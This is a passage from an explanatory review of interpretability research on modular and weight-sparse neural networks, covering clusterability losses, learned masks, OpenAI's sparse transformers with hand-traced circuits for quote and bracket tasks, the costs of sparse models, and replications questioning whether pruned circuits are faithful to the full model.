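| Workshop paper, 2024 | Yes: they learn different, disjoint circuits for CIFAR-10 classes | Yes |
| "Aids interpretability", 2025 | Yes: on CIFAR-10 classes and in GPT-2 | Yes |
| Retitled version | No more than in ordinary models | Yes |

The main change in the retitled version is that it also applies the on and off tests to models trained without the loss, for CIFAR-10, GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma, Google's family of open language models. Training with the loss did not produce the expected gain in specialisation. The earlier version already included an ordinary GPT-2 model for comparison, so in that case the interpretation had to change. The retitled version's caption for the GPT-2 figure conflicts with the old interpretation, which an appendix still repeats.

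An ordinary network needs the same test because even arbitrary blocks of its neurons can look specialised. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) measured this in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*. They trained small image classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes in three ways: normally, with the clusterability loss, and with competitive routing. Under competitive routing, only the most active of a layer's four modules passes on its output, much as in a mixture-of-experts model. Extra loss terms encourage a clear winner for each picture and even use of the modules overall.

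The researchers measured the mutual information between a picture's class and the module that responds most strongly to it, which can be at most 1.39 nats with four modules. They also assigned each class to the module that responded to it most often, silenced each module in turn, and compared how much accuracy fell on that module's classes and on the others. The table gives the results for one hidden layer.

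| Training | Accuracy | Class information | Drop on own classes (points) | Drop on other classes (points) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.036 | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Clusterability loss | 57.7% | 0.049 | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
| Competitive routing | 57.8% | 0.649 | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |

The ordinary network has a gap of 10.6 points even though its "modules" are arbitrary blocks. Some gap is expected because each class belongs to the block that responds to it most often. A researcher who tested only a modular network could easily mistake this gap for an effect of the training.

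The two measures give different results for the clusterability loss. Class information was barely higher than in the ordinary network, which fits the revised conclusion of Golechha and colleagues, but the ablation gap was twice as large in this layer and about twice as large in the next. However, the classes were divided unevenly among the four modules. In the next layer, the division was equivalent to an even split between only 1.7 of them. Rossigneux and Haroun don't report how much the ablation results vary between training runs, so these results are weaker evidence than the information scores, which are averages over several runs. For competitive routing, the information score was 13 times that of the clusterability loss, but the ablation gap in the first of these two layers was hardly larger than the ordinary network's.

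### Two modules and two digits

*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) uses a task with an obvious division of work, unlike the preceding experiments, where nobody knew in advance how the network should divide its work. The network has two modules of 100 neurons, each densely connected inside, and each module sees one handwritten digit. The network must report one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit if not. Each module can recognise its own digit and needs only one bit from the other module, indicating whether the other digit is odd or even.

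The researchers fixed the share p of possible connections between the modules, from a single connection each way up to all 10,000. Training could move these connections but not add to them. The modularity score then depends only on p:

Q = ½ × (1 − p) / (1 + p)

To measure specialisation, they compared how well a module serves its own digit with how well it serves the other one:

specialisation = (score on own digit − score on other digit) / (sum of the two scores)

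A module that scores 0.9 on its own digit and 0.3 on the other has a specialisation of 0.5. The scores came from three tests. In the bottleneck test, the researchers retrained only the output weights to read a digit from five neurons at the end of the module. In the mask test, they looked for the 5% of the network's weights that best recognised a digit and counted how many lay in the module. In the correlation test, they measured how similar the module's activity stayed when one digit was fixed and the other varied.

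| Share of connections between modules | Connections each way | Q | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1,800 | 0.35 | Little or none |
| 11% | 1,100 | 0.40 | Begins to rise substantially in the mask test |
| 1% | 100 | 0.49 | Begins to rise in the other two tests |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.50 | Highest in all three |

For two equal modules, Q cannot exceed 0.5. Most of the change in function therefore happens where Q hardly changes, and a score of 0.35 or 0.40, which many researchers would call modular, is little evidence of what the modules do. If all weights were the same size, the 1% threshold would correspond to a C of 0.990 on Golechha and colleagues' scale, slightly above the 0.983 that Pythia reached with two clusters. A threshold from a toy network may not apply to a language model, but it shows that a score near 1 can still be too low to establish that modules do separate jobs.

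Béna and Goodman suggest that the threshold may be so extreme because the modules need to exchange only one bit. In their expanded study, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), specialisation was still weak when Q was above 0.4 with only 25 neurons per module. It was stronger when the modules received different kinds of input, such as digits and letters. High correlation between the two digits prevented it. When both modules could see both digits, whether they specialised depended on how many neurons they had. They did so once each was too small to recognise both digits by itself.

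### Masks that find the weights for one function

Specialisation can also develop in a network that nobody has divided into modules. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, look for it in individual weights, because two functions can share a neuron while using different weights to reach it. They freeze a trained network and give every weight a gate that is either open or closed. Training then adjusts only the gates, so that the network performs one chosen function with as few weights as possible. The open gates mark the weights which that function needs. (Louizos and colleagues' gates work similarly, but train together with the weights.)

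A feedforward network and a recurrent network each learned both to add and to multiply two numbers modulo 100, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The masks that selected the weights for each operation overlapped most in the input and output layers and less in the hidden ones. With only the addition weights left, the feedforward network tended to add even when the input specified multiplication. The recurrent network tended to give invalid answers instead, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled.

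Another network had to add one pair of numbers and then a second pair, with separate inputs and outputs for each. It learned two adding circuits, although it could have used one for both pairs. When Csordás and colleagues removed the weights that a feedforward network needed for the first pair, accuracy on that pair fell from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on the second pair stayed at 94%. In a recurrent network, accuracy after the removal was 2% on the first pair and 100% on the second.

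The location of the inputs and outputs therefore mattered more than the similarity of the functions. The two adding circuits are cleanly separated, but someone interpreting the network would have to understand the same operation twice. The researchers also found weights in ordinary image classifiers that mattered for only one class, which is another reason not to assume that ordinary networks lack specialisation.

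One weakness of masks, as Béna and Goodman note, is that training one can uncover a subnetwork that performs well even in a network with random weights. Their masks worked much better on trained networks, so the masks were detecting something that training had produced. But how much they detect still depends on choices such as how many weights to keep.

### When separation could bring specialisation

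Modules with separate weights will learn separate jobs only if the task has parts that vary independently enough to be worth handling separately. Qian and colleagues' four functions are an easy case because each has its own input and output. Image classification is harder to divide because the same edges and colours help to identify several classes.

The remaining links on every route through the network must also be too narrow for one module to do its work using the other's information. Golechha and colleagues applied their loss only to the MLP matrices of GPT-2, and left clustering the attention heads to future work. Attention heads could therefore still carry information between clusters, even if the MLP matrices were cleanly separated.

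Fully separated modules can still learn the same job if each is able to do all of it. Every cluster in the CIFAR-10 network can use the whole image, so nothing in the loss prevents two clusters from learning the same classes. Dividing the work requires a further constraint, such as giving each module only part of the input or too few neurons to do the whole job. Competition between modules can also divide the work, as in Rossigneux and Haroun's routing, which made the choice of module depend strongly on the class without penalising any weights between modules.

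## Controlled comparisons: transformers trained with most weights at zero

Golechha and colleagues chose the groups of neurons before training. Gao and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, instead limited the number of nonzero weights in every matrix of a small language model, including the attention matrices, and let training determine which connections survived. They then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple behaviours, and did the same in ordinary models that predict text about equally well. OpenAI released the work in November 2025, and the team published it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

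### Training under a limit on nonzero weights

The models are transformers similar to GPT-2, most of them with eight layers and 2,048 channels in the residual stream. They are trained on Python code written by larger OpenAI models. After each training step, the program keeps the weights with the largest magnitudes and sets the rest to zero, with the same fraction kept in every matrix. For example, if four weights are 0.50, −0.30, 0.04 and 0.02 and the limit is two, the program keeps the first two. The optimiser still calculates gradients for the weights at zero, so a weight can become nonzero again if an update makes its magnitude larger than that of the smallest weight kept. The limit also applies to the biases and the token embeddings.

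Training starts with a dense model, and the number of nonzero weights allowed usually falls linearly over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is divided by the square root of the number of nonzero weights. Without this scaling, lowering the limit gradually brought no benefit. The program also usually leaves each neuron at least four nonzero weights, because neurons that lose nearly all their connections tend to stop activating permanently.

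Gao and colleagues compared this procedure with the random gates of Louizos and colleagues on a small language task. The gates gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity. They also sometimes closed altogether, which stopped the model from learning, so the researchers had to set a minimum value for the penalty.

The training also limits activations, but less strictly than weights. At most points in the network, only the quarter of values furthest from zero pass through. This made circuits smaller for a given loss, but a much stricter limit worsened the trade-off between circuit size and loss.

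Two changes to the architecture help keep the sparse part readable. The models replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean, so a channel at zero stays at zero. Each model also has a dense table that adds a score for every possible next token, based only on the current token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. Each entry has an obvious meaning, and the table means the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow each other.

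### Finding the smallest circuit with learned masks

In each of the 20 tasks, the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. For example, it has to close a string with a single or double quotation mark, put a colon or a comma after an item depending on whether the item is in a dictionary or a list, or open a file for reading or writing depending on the file's name. The two versions of a prompt are often almost identical, and in the quotation task only the opening mark differs.

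To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues freeze the model and give every node a mask, as Csordás and colleagues did for individual weights. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or one layer's reading from or writing to one residual channel. Each mask depends on a number between −1 and 1. If the number is positive, the node works normally. If it is negative, the program mean-ablates the node, using its average over the training text. Training adjusts these numbers to minimise:

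task loss + (a constant) × (number of nodes switched on)

An on-off mask has no useful gradient, so the backward calculation uses the slope of a sigmoid curve instead to show which way each number should move. Afterwards, the program searches for the number of nodes at which the task loss is exactly 0.15. At that loss, the model gives the right continuation a probability of about 86%, while guessing between the two continuations would give a loss of 0.69. The researchers tuned the procedure separately for each combination of model and task, using 256 pruning runs each time. At every target loss, the learned masks found much smaller circuits than a simpler method that ranks nodes by their estimated effect on the loss.

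The same mask applies to every prompt and token, so the result is one circuit for the whole task. Fixing nodes at their average also catches parts that copying activations from one prompt to another would miss. In one task, for example, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so copying activations between them leaves the information about the name intact, and a circuit could pass the test without the nodes that track the name. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues got good scores more easily by copying activations, but the circuits were less satisfactory.

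The researchers average the number of edges across tasks with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to very large circuits than an ordinary average does. For circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100 and the ordinary average is 505.

### Circuits 16 times smaller

At the same pretraining loss, the circuits from the sparse model had roughly a sixteenth as many edges as those from the dense model. The ratio stayed about the same when the researchers required a lower or higher task loss. This roughly sixteenfold difference is much larger than the reduction of about 38% that Golechha and colleagues found for their clusterability loss, though they counted parameters and used a different kind of network. In the reverse test, the researchers fixed only the circuit's nodes at their averages and left the rest of the model intact. Performance on the tasks fell sharply, so the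 circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Part of the gap comes from how edges are counted. The masks remove nodes, and every nonzero weight between two surviving nodes then counts as an edge. If each model's circuit keeps ten channels and ten neurons that read from them, the dense circuit has 100 edges, however small some of the weights are, while a sparse circuit with a tenth of these connections has 10. Some of the 100 weights might have almost no effect, and a method that removed edges one at a time could delete them. Gao and colleagues say pruning edges directly would be ideal, but they pruned nodes because it is computationally simpler. Without a comparison based on edge pruning, the 16-fold figure shows that the sparse circuit has far fewer connections to consider, but not how many of the dense circuit's connections matter.

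### Trading capability for smaller circuits

The comparison holds pretraining loss constant. If the total number of weights is held constant instead, training with more of them at zero makes circuits smaller but also makes the model worse at predicting text. A model developer can therefore choose between a more capable model and one with smaller circuits.

Gao and colleagues trained models with between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights, and separately varied the total number of weights by adding channels and neurons while keeping the number of layers constant. Among models with the same number of nonzero weights, the wider ones had both lower loss and smaller circuits. Wider models are more flexible because training can place the same number of connections in more positions. They are also easier to trace because each neuron has fewer connections on average. A million incoming weights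 spread over 10,000 neurons is 100 per neuron, but over 40,000 neurons it is 25.

Training on more text, by contrast, lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger. The improvement therefore seems to come from giving concepts more room, not simply from making the model better.

### Closing a string

Besides measuring circuit size, the researchers worked through three circuits by hand. The simplest closes a string with the right quotation mark. In the model's vocabulary, an opening parenthesis and the quotation mark after it form a single token. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and the researchers' diagram shows all of them. A channel counts as a new node each time a layer reads from it or writes to it, which is why two channels appear twice in this table:

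| Place in the model | Nodes | What they carry |
|---|---|---|
| Read by the first MLP | Channels 205 and 207 | One marks an opening single quote, the other an opening double quote |
| Inside the first MLP | Neurons 863 and 2790 | One fires for single quotes, the other for double quotes |
| Written by the first MLP | Channels 985 and 460 | 985 is positive for either quote; 460 is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one |
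| Read by an attention head in layer 10 | Channels 985 and 460 | The same two signals |
| Inside the attention head | One query, one key and one value channel | Where to look, and what to copy from there |
| Written by the attention head | Channel 83 | The type of quote that opened the string |

Six of the nine edges are inside the MLP, which in effect adds the two quote signals to get channel 985 and subtracts one from the other to get channel 460. A seventh edge carries channel 985 to the attention head's key, which marks the positions to attend to. The last two carry channel 460 to the head's value and from there to channel 83.

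To find the opening quote from the end of the string, the head multiplies its query by each token's key to get a score, then converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. If the opening quote scores 6 and each of 20 other tokens scores 0, the quote receives e⁶ / (e⁶ + 20), or about 95%, of the attention. The head therefore copies the value at that position almost exactly. This value is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, and the output layer turns it into a preference for the matching closing mark.

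The description treats the query as a constant. To check this, Gao and colleagues replaced the query with a constant on all the training text, which raised the loss by 0.000026 per token. Setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. The first increase is about 18% of the second, so the query's variation is useful elsewhere, even if this task doesn't need it.

Some of the nodes also keep their meaning outside the task. Across the training text, channel 83 is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones, and near zero elsewhere. The researchers say they chose this example because it is unusually clean, and that other nodes have several meanings.

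### Counting brackets

In the second task, the model has to close a flat list with one square bracket and a nested list with two. The token for an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, which a value channel in a layer 2 attention head sums to detect opening brackets. The head's attention scores are almost equal for all tokens, so it averages the detector's output over everything so far. It writes this average to channel 1249, which measures nesting depth.

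A second head, in layer 4, applies a threshold to the average. It uses an attention sink, which is a fixed score included in the softmax with the tokens' scores, so the sink takes most of the attention if no token scores higher. Suppose that an average of 0.10 gives a token a score of 5, an average of 0.20 gives it 10, and the sink's score is 7.5. If there is only one token, that token gets about 8% of the attention in the first case and 92% in the second. The head therefore adds a strong signal to channel 1079 only when the average is high, and the model then predicts two closing brackets.

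An average is an unreliable way to count. The following illustration uses a detector that outputs 1 at each opening bracket and a threshold of 0.15:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets predicted | Correct number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One | One |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two | Two |
| Nested list with a long row | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One | Two |
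| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two | One |

The model made both kinds of mistake. A comment containing an unmatched bracket led it to close a flat list with two brackets. When the researchers lengthened a nested list, testing up to about 70 elements, the activity of channel 1249 fell and the model began to predict a single bracket. This happened in the full model, not just in the extracted circuit. Dense models of similar capability also made such mistakes, so the weakness is not unique to sparse models.

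This is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit or a tidy diagram, because the researchers used their description of the circuit to predict the model's mistakes on inputs unlike those they had used to find it. It is less clear how much the sparse model helped. The researchers did not compare their predictions with those of people who had studied a dense model, or who had only tried prompts. Since dense models make the same mistake, someone testing long lists could have found it without looking inside any model. The shared mistake also doesn't prove that a dense model uses the same circuit, because other ways of counting could fail on long lists too.

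The description also leaves out parts of the model used in the task. Attention in layer 3 strengthens the depth signal, but the researchers removed it and scaled up the output of layer 2 to compensate. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition, so they checked whether the layer 3 signal was redundant. Deleting it raised the loss on training text by 0.004 per token, while replacing it with a scaled copy of the layer 2 signal raised the loss by 0.0007, so the layer 3 signal is mostly, but not entirely, a copy of the layer 2 signal.

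### Tracking the type of a variable

The third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. The code first defines the variable as one or the other, and the model later has to continue with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string. Gao and colleagues believe that the model does this in two steps. When the code defines the variable, a head in layer 4 copies the variable's name onto the token that specifies the type. When the name appears again, a head in layer 6 uses it as a query to find that token and copies the type from there. The researchers call this computation only partially interpretable. They describe the two steps but, unlike with the string circuit, they don't label the individual signals in the seven attention channels.

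### How typical these circuits are

A researcher who already has a set of prompts for a task can use ablation to find the relevant edges. To understand a model without knowing in advance which tasks to test, they would have to start from a component and follow all its connections. The researchers therefore also counted every edge between the components they described and the rest of the network:

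| Circuit | Components described | Edges to the rest of the network | Could someone trace it without task data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons and 2 attention channels | 41 | The researchers are optimistic |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283 | Probably difficult |
| Variable type | 7 attention channels | 100 | Possibly difficult |

Even in the string circuit, only 9 of the 41 edges belong to the behaviour in question. For bracket counting, the count of 283 edges excludes another 1,217, which belong to 11 attention channels and 48 neurons left out of the description. Someone without task data would have to work out that these could be ignored.

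The researchers chose the three circuits, which came from two models, because they looked simple. They spent about a day on each, removing unnecessary nodes that the masks had kept and testing their descriptions by changing activations. Across the models of different widths, the average circuit had between several hundred and a few thousand edges, many more than the three diagrams suggest, although some of those edges belong to nodes that a person could remove by hand. Three successes chosen from 20 tasks show that sparse training can produce circuits that a specialist can read in a day, but not how often it does.

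In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted. Outside researchers have since tried to label single weights (*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*) and questioned whether the circuits match the models' real computations (*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*).

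### Bridges to existing dense models

A sparse model trained from scratch doesn't explain a dense model that is already in use. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside a finished dense one, linking them with "bridges" before every attention layer and every MLP. One half of each bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other half converts them back.

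Two models could have matching activations at one point and then use them differently, so the training also runs hybrids of the two. In some hybrids, the dense model processes the text up to some layer, a bridge converts the result, and the sparse model runs the remaining layers. Others start with the sparse model and finish with the dense one. In both cases, the loss penalises any difference between the hybrid's predictions and those of the original dense model. A model with four attention layers and four MLPs allows 256 ways of choosing which model runs each part, so the researchers train only on hybrids that switch once.

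They tested two four-layer bridged models by changing one channel at a time. In the quotation task, they chose a channel in the sparse model that distinguishes single from double quotes. On a prompt with a double quote, they calculated the change that would make the channel look as if the quote were single, and used the bridge to convert it into a change to the dense model's activations. As they strengthened the change, the dense model's probability for a single quote rose steeply. In the other test, the dense model had to end a line with a colon after `while True` and with a new line after `return True`. Changing a channel that marks lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except` made a colon more likely after `return True`, but the effect was weaker.

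These interventions show that a readable channel in the sparse model can point to a direction in the dense model that affects the expected behaviour. They do not show that the dense model computes or uses that signal in the same way. The researchers picked both channels by hand and describe the results as preliminary. They also found that sparse and dense models do poorly on largely the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random seeds. This is consistent with shared circuits, but models trained on the same text could do poorly on the same tokens for other reasons.

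### Why sparse models cost more

Sparse models need between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run, because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, including any zeros. If 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, a block of 128 by 256 weights has only about 33 nonzero entries, but the hardware loads and multiplies all 32,768. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for block multiplication can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the general-purpose circuits, which can skip zeros. Gao and colleagues found that skipping zeros was faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

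Training adds further inefficiencies. The gradients for a weight matrix come from multiplying two dense matrices, even if nearly all the weights are zero. The optimiser also stores its running averages for every weight, and attempts to store fewer of them made training noticeably worse. Many neurons stop firing, which wastes part of the model. Better software could reduce some of these problems, but the researchers expect sparse models of this kind will never be as efficient as dense ones. Nvidia's hardware supports a regular pattern of two zeros in every four weights, but this can at most double the speed of matrix multiplication.

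Gao and colleagues therefore rule out using the method to train or fully interpret the most capable models. They hope instead to train a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. If sparse and dense models turn out to use the same kinds of circuit, researchers could use such a model to learn what to look for in larger ones. Another proposal is to train a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important set of texts, such as those involving deception or refusals, which would take less compute than covering everything a large model does.

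### Difficulty with larger models and more complex behaviour

Gao and colleagues also report difficulty in keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In the circuits for harder tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes, and those nodes also have other functions, though much less than in dense models. This may be because a little superposition is useful even when connections are scarce, or because the models are too narrow. Their widths are in the thousands, whereas sparse autoencoders can have millions of units. Gao and colleagues suggest combining weight sparsity with a mixture-of-experts design, which might allow more nonzero weights in total without more overlap.

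Nodes that are not simply on or off take longer to explain but can still make sense. One node in the bracket circuit has three levels, which correspond to text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list. Some attention keys grow steadily through the text, which directs more attention to recent tokens.

Complex behaviour could require circuits too large for anyone to read, even if every node had a clear label. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, raised this concern in a comment on Gao and colleagues' forum summary. He asked how the method would scale to the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. In the paper, Gao and colleagues say that such circuits may require automated tools, and that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

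### Follow-up work on scale

Barez and colleagues still describe the limit of tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge in their 2026 review. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse model with the dimensions of GPT-2 Small and 26.77 million nonzero weights, and compared it with their method for making an existing model sparse. The method replaces each weight matrix of the dense GPT-2 Small with the product of two sparse matrices. This creates a row of new units between the two matrices, and each unit reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The researchers fitted the matrices, then adjusted the nonzero values to improve the model's predictions.

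| Method | Tokens used | Nonzero weights | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse training from scratch | 2,884 million | 26.77 million | 3.45 |
| Sparse matrices fitted to GPT-2 Small | 4.2 million | 26.77 million | 3.90 |
| The same, with adjusted values | 20.6 million | 26.77 million | 3.44 |

The last method needed less than 1% as many tokens as sparse training, not counting GPT-2 Small's original training text. Its circuits were also more reliable. On two of four tasks, the two models' circuits were about the same size. On the other two, including one that involved filling in an argument name in a function's documentation, removing the sparse-trained model's circuit barely reduced the model's performance or even improved it, so those circuits were not necessary for the behaviour, unlike the ones that Gao and colleagues found.

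However, the comparison is not a strong test of Gao and colleagues' method. About 32% of the weights in the transformer layers were nonzero, compared with 0.1% in OpenAI's sparsest models, and there was no limit on activations. Yan and colleagues also chose circuits by ranking units by their estimated effect, an approach similar to the one that learned masks had clearly beaten. The weak results could come from the training, the lower sparsity or the way circuits were chosen.

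Another of their experiments supports the idea that sparse connections make circuits smaller. They factorised one matrix of GPT-2 Small exactly, in two ways that left the factors dense. Both versions needed more edges than the sparse factors to reproduce the same behaviour, so the advantage came from the sparse connections and not just from the new units. The sparse factors' advantage over two other methods of finding units also held in a model with 27 billion parameters, although the researchers replaced only one matrix there. They caution against assuming that every unit has a single meaning or works independently of the others.

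Attention can also be made sparse after ordinary training. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that removes most attention connections while keeping the original pretraining loss. In the tests, most of the model's behaviour then depended on circuits orders of magnitude smaller than before. The paper does not settle whether making attention sparse from the start would produce even simpler circuits.

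Limiting the number of active neurons while leaving the weights dense can make individual neurons easier to label. In *Sparse Transformer*, a language model's descriptions of individual neurons predicted with 87% accuracy whether those neurons would fire on new text, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss.

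## Replications: whether the small circuits describe what the model does

A circuit can give the right answers without working the way the full model does. Gao and colleagues showed that their circuits, about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model, are sufficient and necessary for the tasks under mean ablation, which replaces a node's value with its average. They also say that the circuits do not fully meet a stricter standard, causal scrubbing, which has two requirements. Swapping two values of a node that supposedly mean the same thing should not affect performance, and neither should replacing the value of a supposedly irrelevant node with any value it takes on ordinary text. In early results, they found the second requirement much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

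They argue that mean ablation is still unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because pushing a model into unnatural states should hurt its performance much more often than help. This is plausible for nodes chosen at random, but a pruning program searches for nodes that give a low loss. A model with 10,000 nodes has more than 10^87 subsets of 30, so the program may find a rare one for which the unnatural state helps.

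### A replication on English text

In February 2026, Drori reported a replication using new code and models trained on simple English stories instead of Python. There were three tasks:

| Task | Example | What the model has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | "when Leo slept," | "he" or "she", to match the name |
| Two names | "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" | "him" or "her", to match the first name |
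| Question marks | A short sentence without its final mark | A question mark or a full stop |

On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the question-mark task, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. Drori measured circuits in nodes, whereas Gao and colleagues counted edges. Having fewer connections between nodes automatically lowers an edge count but not a node count, so the replication suggests that the sparse models' advantage doesn't come entirely from counting edges.

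The circuits also looked readable. In the two-name circuit, an attention head attends mainly to the start of the prompt, where the first name is. It reads signals for male and female names there and writes the result to a node. The node is positive for a female name and negative for a male one, and a positive value makes "him" less likely.

Drori found that setting removed nodes to zero (zero ablation), instead of to their averages, usually gave much smaller circuits for the same loss, and used zero ablation for the rest of the project. The faithfulness tests therefore apply most directly to circuits found this way.

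### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori changed the pronoun task so that the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. English has no such rule, so the model had no reason to learn it. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which means a probability of roughly 95% or more for the target word. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

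A likely explanation is that the model already distinguishes male from female names, and has other nodes that make "is" or "when" more likely for unrelated reasons. Removing nearly everything else can turn these parts into a new mechanism. The nonsense circuit was three times as large as the real one, so a circuit's size is some evidence of whether it is real. But a 30-node circuit with a low loss does not establish that the full model has the behaviour, let alone that it uses those nodes for it.

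### Missing attention and changed roles

In the full model, one attention head attends strongly from the last token of a pronoun prompt to the name. The circuit for the task keeps some of the head's value channels but none of its queries or keys. Without queries and keys, every token gets the same attention score, so in an eight-token prompt the name receives only an eighth of the attention. The circuit still works because the values it keeps are strong on names and close to zero on other tokens, so their average carries a faint signal of the name's gender. Anyone who studied only this circuit would miss the step in which the full model attends mainly to the name.

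Some of the nodes that remain in a circuit also do something different there. Drori gives three examples:

| Node | In the circuit | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, two-name task | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Layer 1 attention output, two-name task | At the last token, positive only if the first name is female | At the last token, doesn't depend on the first name |
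| Layer 1 MLP output, question-mark task | Negative on questions and near zero elsewhere | At the last token, doesn't predict whether the sentence is a question |

The first change could be little more than a constant shift, since the node's activation is higher for male names than for female ones in both cases. The other two are more serious, because the nodes in the full model lack the information they carry in the circuit. This can happen if a node receives two signals that cancel. Suppose one input adds 1 for a female name and another subtracts 1. The node's activation then doesn't depend on gender, but if pruning removes the second input, the node becomes a gender detector. A label based on its activity in the circuit would be wrong for the full model.

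### Failure on same-gender prompts

The two-name prompts that Drori used for pruning always paired a male name with a female one. On such prompts, a model can get the pronoun right either by matching the gender of the first name, as the task requires, or by using the opposite gender to the second name. To separate these methods, Drori tested prompts with two names of the same gender, such as "when Leo was at the store, Samuel urged", where the second method gives "her" instead of "him".

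The full model, which had 3,072 channels, was right 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% when they were the same. Drori pruned it 100 times, changing the random starting masks and the order of the data, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts. Others did much better, so the random seed could determine which explanation a researcher found.

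Including same-gender prompts in the pruning data would have ruled out the second method, so the result is partly due to the choice of prompts. The full model might also contain both methods, with the first usually outweighing the second. The circuit would then describe a minor part of the model rather than something pruning created. Even so, anyone using the circuit to predict the model's behaviour would expect failures on prompts that the model usually gets right. By contrast, the bracket-counting circuit of Gao and colleagues correctly predicted mistakes that the unpruned model made.

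### How LayerNorm amplifies a small circuit

Drori suggests that LayerNorm helps such small circuits reach a low loss. Pruning removes most of what the nodes write to the residual stream, so the values in the stream shrink. LayerNorm then divides them by a smaller number, which magnifies whatever the circuit still writes.

In this example, the stream has four channels, and the first carries the answer. The model divides each channel by the root mean square of all four, which is the square root of their average squared value. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, but the example leaves that out. The right answer's score exceeds the wrong answer's by five times the first channel's value after the division.

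| | Channels | Divisor | Answer channel after division | Probability of the right answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2, 4, −4, 8 | 5 | 0.40 | 88% | 0.13 |
| Circuit | 0.5, 0.1, −0.1, 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.67 | Over 99.9% | Below 0.001 |
| Circuit with the full model's divisor | 0.5, 0.1, −0.1, 0.3 | 5 | 0.10 | 62% | 0.47 |

The circuit produces only a quarter of the full model's answer signal, yet it is more confident than the full model. With the full model's divisor, the circuit's loss is above the target of 0.15, and pruning would have to keep more nodes to reach that target.

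Drori ran this test by saving the full model's divisors on each batch of text and using them in the pruned model. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach a given loss. Fixing the divisors also produced circuits that did better on same-gender prompts in the 3,072-channel model but, to Drori's surprise, worse in a 1,024-channel model. The pruning settings may explain the difference, because Drori tuned them once for each model and task and used them for all 100 runs.

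Amplification could also come from a step after pruning, in which Gao and colleagues fit a scale and a shift to the circuit's output scores. They do this because the pruned models are often badly calibrated, and they say it is unclear whether it is justified in general. A scale above 1 strengthens a weak signal in much the same way as a small divisor in LayerNorm.

### A flawed extraction method and a possible remedy

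Drori blames the method of extracting circuits and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is promising. In hindsight, Drori thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but that these would have had around 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. Drori proposes finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. Until someone does this, the 16-fold difference is only between the smallest circuits that pruning can find, which may not be the circuits that the two models use.

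Faithfulness is difficult to measure. Drori removed nodes from the full model one at a time, listed the 20 or so that mattered most for a task, and counted how many were in the circuit. Every circuit scored badly. But many of the nodes missing from the circuits were active on all kinds of text and seemed only to keep other activations in their normal range, much as a bias does. Leaving them out may not make an explanation wrong, so Drori did not rely on this measure.

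A researcher who commented on Drori's post proposed removing varying subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, instead of all of them at once. Suppose the circuit adds 1 to the score of the right answer, while two nodes outside it, C and D, add 3 and subtract 3 respectively. Setting both to zero leaves the total at 1, so they appear irrelevant. Setting only C to zero lowers the total to −2 and reverses the answer. Removing one of the two at random would expose the problem half the time. An adversarial version of the test searches for the subset whose removal does the most damage.

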